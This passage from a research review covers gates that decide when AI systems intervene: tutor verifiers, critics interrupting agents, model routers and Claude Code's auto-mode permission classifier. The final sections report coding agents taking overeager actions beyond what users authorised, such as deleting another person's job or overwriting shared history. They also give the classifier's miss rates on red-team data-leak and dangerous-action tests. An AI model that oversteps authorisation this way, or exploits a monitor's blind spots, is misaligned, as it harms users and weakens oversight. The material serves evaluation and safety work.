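In a harder test, the student had to solve an easy, a medium and a difficult version of a problem within 20 turns. Here Pal and colleagues added a *verifier*, a model that checks each of the tutor's decisions to accept against the reference answer. If the verifier can't confirm that the student is right, the tutor asks for justification instead. Another rule stops the tutor from accepting anything that looks like a final answer but doesn't match the reference.

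With the penalty, DICE got the student through all three versions in 141 of 250 sessions (56.4%), compared with 110 (44.0%) for the best baseline, a version of a steering method called StratL. The difference is too large to put down to chance. The penalty may have contributed little, since DICE without it succeeded in 133 sessions. DICE never accepted a wrong final answer, but the matching rule practically guarantees this. With the verifier removed, it accepted wrong final answers at a rate of 29.1%, although it still succeeded in 52.0% of sessions.

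### Splitting the decisions or training the gate

Removing every component of DICE reduces the success rate from 56.4% to 21.6%. Pal and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of the learned action policy. But all the reported figures for this ablation are identical to those for the model prompted to ask Socratic questions. The comparison therefore removes the separate gate, its training on thousands of labelled examples and the answer checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

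A fairer test would train a single model on the same labels to write the action and the message together. Pal and colleagues did not run one, but their tests of the gate alone suggest that training matters a lot. Before training on the task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the labelled action only 15% of the time, although always accepting would have been right 39% of the time, and its over-intervention rate was 27%. Ordinary training on the labels raised accuracy to 76% and cut over-intervention to 1.8%. Weighting by Intervention Value mainly improved the choice of action, raising accuracy to 85% while reducing over-intervention only slightly further, to 1.4%.

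As with other explicit gates, an engineer can inspect DICE's decisions and change λ without retraining. The same model was less accurate when Pal and colleagues trained it to write a diagnosis of the student's reply before choosing an action (58%) than when it only chose the action (76%).

### Tests with real students

Simulated students can't show whether any of this helps people learn. In 2019, Maniktala and colleagues tested a gate on university students using a tutor for logic proofs. At the start of each step, the gate predicted whether the student was about to waste time or take an inefficient route. If so, the tutor showed a partly worked next step, which a separate method had generated from earlier students' solutions. The gate's training labels also came from what earlier students went on to do, so it did not have to imitate an annotator who knew the answer.

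The gate triggered hints on about 23% of steps. On a later test without hints, students who had received these hints finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 for a control group that had received hints only on request, and their proofs were more efficient. They had also received more hints, 34 compared with 14, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. However, among students in earlier terms who had received hints at random moments, those who received more hints tended to take longer on the test, so more help alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

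A recent trial with a single language model was less conclusive. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper under a phone camera. One group's tutor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could speak without being asked. At regular intervals, it chose whether to correct a clear and consequential error, help with a step where the learner had stalled, or wait. Waiting was the default, and a pause alone did not count as evidence that the learner was stuck.

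This tutor sent an average of 4.2 unprompted messages in 35 minutes. It had no separately trained gate, but it followed specific rules about what justified an intervention, and the software enforced a quiet period after each message. These limits may explain why it intervened much less often than the teachers in INT-BENCH, although the models and tasks also differed. Learners who received the unprompted help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often.

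Scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine across the whole study. There was no detectable difference between the group whose tutor could speak first and the two groups whose tutors spoke only when asked, but the study was too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.9 points. Among learners who started with low scores, those whose tutor could speak first scored about one point higher than those whose tutor could also see the page but had to wait for a question. The margin of error for that difference included zero, and Kotalwar and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for a larger study.

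## Critics that interrupt a working agent

A badly timed warning can make an agent fail a long task, because every later step depends on how the agent reacts. The potential harm is greater than with a badly timed hint to a student, which may only keep the student from finding one step alone. For agents, a critic that can trigger a correction often decides whether to intervene.

The critics discussed here run alongside a trained agent and interrupt it while it works. "Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where *actor-critic* training uses one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. Engineers normally discard this kind of critic once training ends.

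### How the loop works

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple critic on agents built from the models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. After each step, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will fail the task. If the estimate is above 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways. A *rollback* undoes the latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. A *warning* leaves the action in place and adds a message saying that the critic predicts failure and that the agent should reconsider. The critic can intervene up to three times per task.

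The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from agents working on questions from HotPotQA and GAIA. Each step's label recorded whether the agent eventually succeeded. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks held out from training. This training taught it to predict failure but did not measure whether an interruption would help.

### The disruption-recovery formula

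Suppose an engineer runs an agent on the same tasks with and without a critic. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The *recovery rate* r is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and the *disruption rate* d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures. Per task, the critic adds p × r successes and removes (1 − p) × d, so

**change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d**

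This is positive exactly when p > d/(r + d), which is Horvitz's threshold with r as the benefit and d as the harm. But p is now an average over all tasks, so an engineer can use the rule to decide whether to install the critic. An installed critic still needs its own threshold for each step.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. They ran one with Qwen on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate was about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate is above this threshold, so the critic should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

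The formula matches the pilot's measured gain of 4.7 points with rollback, but this is weak evidence for the formula because both are calculated from the same runs. The figures are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which the critic rescued 16 of 134 failures and disrupted nine of 16 successes. The disruption rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 16 runs. On the full set of 202 tasks, where the agent failed 94% of the time, the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about eight points. The measured gain was 2.1 points with rollback and 2.8 with the best version of the critic, so the pilot's rates gave the right direction but overestimated the size.

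### Two corrections, with and without calibration

The main experiment crossed the two corrections with raw and calibrated versions of the critic's score. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
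| HotPotQA, MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

On HotPotQA, no version of the critic improved any agent, and MiniMax lost at least about 26 points with every version. The results were similar on GAIA, where MiniMax's success rate fell from 47% to between 12% and 17%, though that test had only 30 tasks.

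The evidence for a benefit is much weaker. Qwen's 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the test could reliably detect only gains of about four points or more. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

Calibration rescales the critic's scores by a number fitted separately for each agent. In this experiment it moved scores towards 0.5, which had the same effect as raising the threshold for intervening. For GLM, a raw score of 0.90 became 0.56, too low to trigger an intervention. The average number of interventions per task fell from 2.50 to 0.73. For MiniMax, the same raw score became 0.89, and the number of interventions hardly changed.

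On ALFWorld, calibration reduced Qwen's gain from 2.8 to 2.0 points with warnings and from 2.1 to 1.1 points with rollback. Vasudev and colleagues suggest that calibration suppressed too many early interventions when nearly every run needed rescuing. The threshold of 0.6 also did not reflect the benefits and downsides of intervening.

### Why the critic did harm

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks where the agent would have succeeded immediately. In one case, the question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but started a search after the critic interrupted. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of tasks with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

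Blocking early interventions does not reliably make a critic helpful. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate was 53% with a critic that could intervene only after step 5, compared with 51% with the ordinary critic in that test and 57% with no critic. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the gain from warnings and turned the gain from rollback into a loss.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents react to corrections, and that the critic's accuracy matters less. Their comparison with random interruptions suggests that accuracy was also a problem. When they interrupted Qwen at random, about as often as the critic did, it succeeded on 49% of tasks, two points below its result with the critic. A critic that could nearly always tell failing runs from successful ones should have done much better than random interruption.

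The AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well the critic chose when to intervene. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, and every step of a failed run counted as a failure. A critic could score well by recognising difficult questions or long runs, without detecting whether the agent had just made a mistake. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that confusing a hard task with a failing run can misrepresent how suitable a predictor is for interventions. The critic's AUROC was lowest for MiniMax, at 0.90.

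An agent's recovery and disruption rates can also vary with the task. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, GLM's rates were 25% and 15%, which gives a threshold failure rate of about 38%. GLM failed 66% of GAIA tasks, so the critic should have helped it there, but every version of the critic lowered its score. Engineers therefore need to measure both rates on the tasks the critic is intended for.

Even a correct alarm may not justify an interruption, because agents often fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If later models continue this trend, a critic that reacts to every error will more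 often interrupt agents that would have corrected themselves. Duan and colleagues trained a gate to predict which errors would persist, but they did not test whether acting on its predictions improved the agents' results.

### Timing against content

If the timing and content of an intervention both matter, an experiment should vary them independently. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models playing students with ADHD. In long conversations, these models gradually stop showing the symptoms they were told to show. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every fourth turn, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54.

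Corrections came either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each correction was either the full description of the student or a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, which made four kinds of intervention. In a fifth kind, the same change in score triggered the correction, but another model wrote it. That model received the ratings for each symptom and told the student which behaviours to show more or less.

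The table gives the average fall in the score between ratings, starting from the second rating, after which corrections could begin.

| Correction | Fixed schedule | Triggered by drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Full description | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | not tested | 0.32 |

Without any correction, the score fell by 2.39 points between ratings. Triggered timing reduced the fall by an average of only 0.11 points across the first two kinds of content, which could easily be chance. The triggered versions also intervened more often, typically four or five times per conversation. Replacing the reminder with the full description reduced the fall by 0.28 points, a small but statistically significant difference.

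The specific instructions reduced the rate of decline by 87%, so the ratings were far more useful for choosing a correction than for deciding when to make it. Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers measured success, since the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated. The researchers also didn't test the specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so it's unclear whether they needed the trigger. A reminder to stay in character also risks less disruption than a warning, which can make an agent abandon a correct answer.

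### Corrections that help a working agent

The HotPotQA experiment used deliberately simple corrections, and its standard warning did not identify an error. Vasudev and colleagues also tried having the agent's own model write an explanation whenever the critic raised an alarm. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0% with the explanation, still below the 57.0% it achieved without intervention. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% with the standard warning to 24.7% with the explanation.

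*RIPPLE* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that accurate content matters. Xu, Xu and colleagues stopped a coding agent at chosen moments and changed only the critique it received, keeping the agent, the code and the remaining budget the same.

| Critique | Agent recovered | Agent broke working tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic, of similar length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
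| Fluent but wrong | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic critique was barely better than none, and the wrong one was much worse. Delaying the full critique by five turns reduced recovery by 16.9 points. The test may overstate how much a critique would affect an ordinary agent, because Xu and colleagues had trained this one to act on critiques.

They also ran the untrained agent, Qwen3.5-27B, with a critic that wrote specific critiques during the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 50.8% to 57.9%, or to 58.4% with a stronger critic. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 74.6% to 76.0%, or to 76.4% with the stronger critic. On HotPotQA, by contrast, agents that often succeeded alone gained nothing from a critic. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the agent, the tasks and the critic all differed.

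Xu and colleagues then trained a single agent to reflect and correct itself, with separate training signals for when to reflect, what to diagnose and whether the next actions fixed the problem. It reached 57.3% on SWE-bench Pro without a critic, close to the 57.9% with one, and ran faster. Of all tasks, it solved 8.8% that the original agent had failed and failed 2.3% that the original had solved, which gives a recovery rate of 18% and a disruption rate of 5%. An agent prompted to reflect at regular intervals had rates of 13% and 9%, so the trained agent's advantage came in large part from disrupting fewer tasks.

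An error message can both trigger an intervention and supply its content. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested software that returns errors to the agent and lets it retry. Across 96 comparisons involving four models and six benchmarks, adding this feedback never lowered the score by five points or more. On a version of HotPotQA that supplies the relevant passages, the feedback corrected 63.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures that had produced a visible error and 1.8% of those that had not.

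That success is limited to a narrow range of cases. On SQuAD, another question-answering benchmark, nearly all the rescued answers had violated the required answer format. On programming tasks, Qwen3.5-9B saw an error in at least 70% of runs but repaired no more than 2% of them, because the test results did not show how to fix the error. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar limit with generic interventions, which blocked bad actions but left the agent unable to correct them.

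A stronger model can replace the agent's action instead of describing the problem. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna reviewed the tool calls of a customer-service agent that ran on the much weaker GPT-5 nano. Luna could approve a call, replace it, or ask the customer for more information. The paper tested nine policies, each of which reviewed every call of one kind, such as requests for order details. All nine had positive estimated gains, although none of them predicted failure. Much of the improvement may come from a better model making some of the decisions, and the average effect of reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's requests for information was close to zero.

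The form of the correction can matter as much as the diagnosis. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that agents in ALFWorld often failed because they chose actions that were impossible in the current state. Telling an agent this diagnosis left its success rate at 39%, about the same as before. Ranking the possible actions and showing the agent only the best 12, together with instructions for recovery, raised the success rate to about 90%. The restriction applied throughout the task, so this result shows the value of good help but doesn't test a critic's timing.

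### Predicting the effect of an interruption

A gate can also learn from the results of intervening. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using ALFWorld tasks in which they gave an agent outdated or missing observations. They copied each run at the same point, intervened in one copy and let the other continue. The intervention was a "refresh" that made the agent look at its surroundings again. In one set of 106 tasks with outdated observations, the refresh rescued 17 runs and ruined ten. When the observations were correct, it rescued two and ruined six.

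Their gate estimates the chance of success with and without a refresh, much as Intervention Value compares a tutor's help with moving on. It also requires a high probability that the observation is faulty, and it gives extra weight to the risk of ruining a good run. Across 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and ruining two. A gate that only detected faulty observations, and intervened about as often, raised the rate by 2.0 points. The difference between the two gates could be due to chance.

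This improvement came from choosing when to apply a simple correction to an agent that already succeeded 70% of the time. Selective timing can therefore avoid the harm that Vasudev and colleagues found, at least when the correction was designed to fix the fault in question. The content of the new observation was not essential in most cases. In a separate test, the refresh rescued ten runs, and eight of those also succeeded when the agent looked again but never received the result.

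### What perfect timing can achieve

A perfect critic would intervene only on runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each agent twice and always keeping the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. For Qwen, a second attempt would rescue about 26% of failures, compared with 18% for rollback with a perfect critic.

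When corrections are poor, accurate timing mainly prevents harm. MiniMax failed 36% of the HotPotQA tasks without the critic, and its results imply a recovery rate of 11% and a disruption rate of 46%. Perfect timing would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of four, but switching the critic off would also avoid the loss. Better corrections that raised the recovery rate to 50% without changing the disruption rate would still lose about 12 points, but would gain 18 with perfect timing.

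## Routers, requests for help and permission checks

A critic usually leaves the same agent to finish the task, but other gates change who acts next. A router chooses which model answers a request, a help policy passes control to an expert, and a permission check determines whether an agent may carry out its proposed action.

### Predicting whether a cheap model will do

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, 60 times as much as Claude 3 Haiku at $1.25. A *router* is a gate that reads a request before any model has answered it and estimates whether the cheaper model can answer it well enough. In deferral theory, the more expensive model is the expert.

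Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, gave the router two parts. One estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The other is a threshold, α:

**use the strong model if P(strong model wins | request) ≥ α**

Suppose the estimate is 0.15 for converting miles to kilometres and 0.7 for finding the gap in a long proof. If α is 0.4, the router sends the conversion to the cheap model and the proof to the expensive one. Raising α sends more requests to the cheap model.

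The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. After cleaning, Ong and colleagues had about 65,000 votes on 64 models, which left few votes for any particular pair. So they sorted the models into ten tiers and trained the router to predict when a model from the top two tiers would beat one from the third. They trained it on the requests and the names of the winners, but not the answers. They also spent about $700 to add about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) calls RouteLLM the most prominent router trained on preferences.

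In their evaluation, Ong and colleagues fixed the share of requests that could go to the strong model, then found the α that produced that share. This tests how well the router ranks requests but not how well it is calibrated.

Their measure of quality is the *performance gap recovered*:

**(router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)**

If the weak model scores 60, the strong one 80 and the router 75, the router has recovered 75% of the gap. Random routing is a strong baseline, because sending a random half of requests to the strong model recovers half of the gap on average. In the paper's illustration, a router recovered half of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 by sending GPT-4 about 37% of requests. With a price ratio of 60, that would cost 38% as much as always using GPT-4, while random routing would cost 51%. Most of the saving therefore comes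 from accepting weaker answers, and choosing which requests go to GPT-4 makes the router a quarter cheaper than random routing.

Ong and colleagues report that their best routers more than halved costs with little loss of quality, and that the routers also worked with pairs of models absent from the training data. Those models and prices are now out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the router, like other early gates, decides before the cheap model has answered. The main alternative is to let the cheap model answer first and pass the request to a more expensive one if the answer looks unreliable, but this takes longer.

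### OpenAI's router

In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), it chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' preferences, measured correctness and users' own switches between models. A user who switches to the reasoning model by hand is in effect labelling a routing mistake. The announcement gave no error rate for the router and presented the arrangement as temporary, because OpenAI planned to merge the models into one.

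In September, OpenAI gave the router a second purpose. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

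According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an update on 3 October made the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, as good as the reasoning model at handling sensitive conversations. For users who had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning, the router began sending these conversations to Instant, which replied sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The old routing rule was no longer the best one because the improvement to Instant had removed the reason for preferring the reasoning model.

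Later safety work concentrated on context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary by itself but worrying after earlier messages. A gate that reads only the latest message cannot connect it to the earlier ones. OpenAI trained its models to make that connection and used a separate model to write short safety notes that carry over between conversations. In its tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%.

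OpenAI gradually withdrew automatic routing for hard questions. According to the release notes, it ended for Free and Go users in December 2025. In March 2026 it moved into a settings menu for paying users, and in September it ended for Plus and Pro users. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety.

Users now mostly decide for themselves how hard the model thinks. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider that lets paying users set how much the model thinks, and a "Think" button for free users. The planned merger of the separate models into one has also largely happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a single model, GPT-6 Sol, behind every level from Instant to Extra High.

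ChatGPT still has some automatic gates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning while the user has Instant selected. The added reasoning can use up the user's reasoning allowance. Another feature, Fast answers, skips personalisation when a question doesn't need it and a high-confidence answer is ready. Users can turn Fast answers off.

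None of this shows that the router chose badly. OpenAI said it made the change on the free plan "to maximize choice", and the release notes give no reason for Plus and Pro. But OpenAI kept automatic routing for people in acute distress, which suggests a distinction between the router's two purposes. If a router misjudges how hard a question is, the user gets a slower or weaker answer and can easily try again. Someone in acute distress is less likely to notice that another model would be better.

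### Asking an expert the agent has never met

A router can learn from thousands of comparisons between the models it chooses between, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no record of how the available expert behaves. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control".

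The agent, called the *novice*, has mastered a set of training tasks. At test time it gets a different version of them, such as a maze of another size, with an expert available. At every step, a separate *coordination policy* decides whether the novice or the expert chooses the next action, so control can pass to the expert and back. The policy can use the current situation and the novice's internal activity, but it has no access to the expert's internals. Its developers must finish it before they can run it with the expert or on the test tasks.

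Each step by the expert has a price of α × R, where R is the average reward per step when the expert does everything and α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert alone earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R is 0.2. With α at 0.5, each expert step costs 0.1 points:

| Who acts | Reward | Price of expert steps | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expert only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert on the 20 hardest steps | 9 | 2 | 7 |

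At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert would score zero. The benchmark combines results across several values of α because users will differ in how much they value an expert's time.

A gate based on confidence still needs a threshold, and developers can't tune it on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues instead tuned it in a simulation of the test. They trained a weaker novice on only a few of the training tasks, had the real novice act as the expert, and kept the threshold that worked best. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do at test time. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't create a suitable weak novice.

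They compared 23 methods in 19 environments (three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks). Many of the gates measured the novice's confidence, for example by the gap in probability between its two most likely actions. Others checked for unfamiliar inputs. No method performed best in more than three environments. In several environments, asking for help at random, at a rate tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested also did little better than random interruptions.

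Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training gates with reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with the real expert present. The ordinary methods often fell far short of these near-ideal gates, especially in the games and robot tasks. Choosing the thresholds from true test results instead of the rehearsal made little difference, except in two of the games. Replacing the simple gates with ones trained by reinforcement learning brought large gains in ten of the 19 environments.

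Danesh and colleagues conclude that the simple gates are too limited to express a good strategy. That is plausible, but the replacement gates had also practised on the test tasks with the real expert, which may explain part of the gap. Among gates trained this way, those whose input included the raw situation usually did better than those that had only the novice's internal activity or action probabilities. The pattern held in 15 environments. An agent trained only to work alone may not develop a signal of needing help that a gate can easily use.

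YRC-Bench included no agent with "ask for help" among its own actions, so it can't settle whether the gate should be separate. Its agents are small networks trained for games and robot tasks, and its experts are programs whose help is equally good however often the agent asks.

### When the expert is a tired person

People who are asked for approval all day get worse at reviewing requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026.

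If nearly every command is harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly every command, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Comparing rejection rates is more informative. Users reject only 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they clearly push back when asked to approve a whole approach.

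The two rates measure different things, though. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch more dangers in plans. A plan also presents the main choices together, whereas permission prompts appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. The comparison supports asking people fewer, larger questions, but it doesn't show how well they would answer them.

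Many users had already weakened the permission checks themselves. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle course between approving everything by hand and approving nothing. It works in five steps:

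1. The agent proposes an action.
2. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
3. Every other action goes to a classifier, a separate call to a language model (originally Claude Sonnet 4.6). It gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking.
4. If that quick verdict is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.
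5. If the final verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The classifier mainly looks for *overeager* actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

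The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that the classifier would judge each action without the agent's justification for it. The classifier did worse on real overeager actions when the developers included that material. When given only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

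This is unusually direct evidence for keeping the gate separate from the generator. Cursor's developers had favored a single policy, arguing that a gate benefits from everything the generator has learned, but here the gate did better when given less of the agent's material. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is also easier to read. The restriction has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

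### The two kinds of error

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it should not go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

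Reasoning cancelled about 95% of the needless blocks, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick verdict had caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and harmful such actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, reasoning prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one extra dangerous action. That is worthwhile if the extra action deletes a test file, but perhaps not if it deletes a production database.

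On the same assumption, about 40 of the 48 remaining blocks would still be mistakes, but a needless block usually makes the agent retry only once. Each block cancels a single action and includes the reason, unlike the generic warnings that derailed agents in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's staff chose these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. The sample therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

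The classifier missed fewer dangerous actions when it had more information about the environment in which they occurred. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial dangerous actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier facts such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Across all of Apollo's tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On examples that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of the actions it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the examples to be difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

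### Auto mode against human reviewers

In the August report, Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to reconstruct every combination:

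| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so a human check of this quality adds almost nothing.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the difficult cases for the classifier are those where the user's permission is ambiguous. This may be why auto mode missed 11% of them but 17% of the real overeager actions, although Anthropic had also improved the classifier in the meantime. The study does not report how often either side blocked commands needlessly, so it compares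 only how often each missed dangerous ones. These limits are unlikely to account for the full difference of 75 percentage points.

Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

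### What a separate gate gives an overseer

A permission classifier can produce a log of proposed actions and verdicts, with written reasons for the cases it examined twice. Anthropic studied the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The developers have not yet found a change to the instructions that fixes this weakness without doing more harm than good.

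A log records what the gate decided, but someone still has to determine whether it was right. The share of sessions with a blocked action doesn't show whether the gate is useful or oversensitive. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

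Measuring misses takes much more effort. To estimate a miss rate of around 17% to within five percentage points, an overseer needs about 220 dangerous actions with reliable labels. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, finding that many in ordinary work means checking about 220,000 actions. A measurable error rate is one of the main benefits of a separate gate for an overseer, but measuring it for rare dangers takes this much checking.

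An overseer can also adjust the gate without retraining the agent. RouteLLM has a numeric threshold to adjust, while auto mode has written rules about which services to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Some of auto mode's prohibitions hold even if the user asks for the action. Written rules are easier to understand than a numeric threshold, but their effect on error rates is harder to predict. At the healthcare company Garner Health, one manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, a preference that no single threshold could express.

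The gate can't affect actions that never reach it, such as edits inside the project folder, and like any filter, it can't improve a poor proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the classifier had too little information about the environment.

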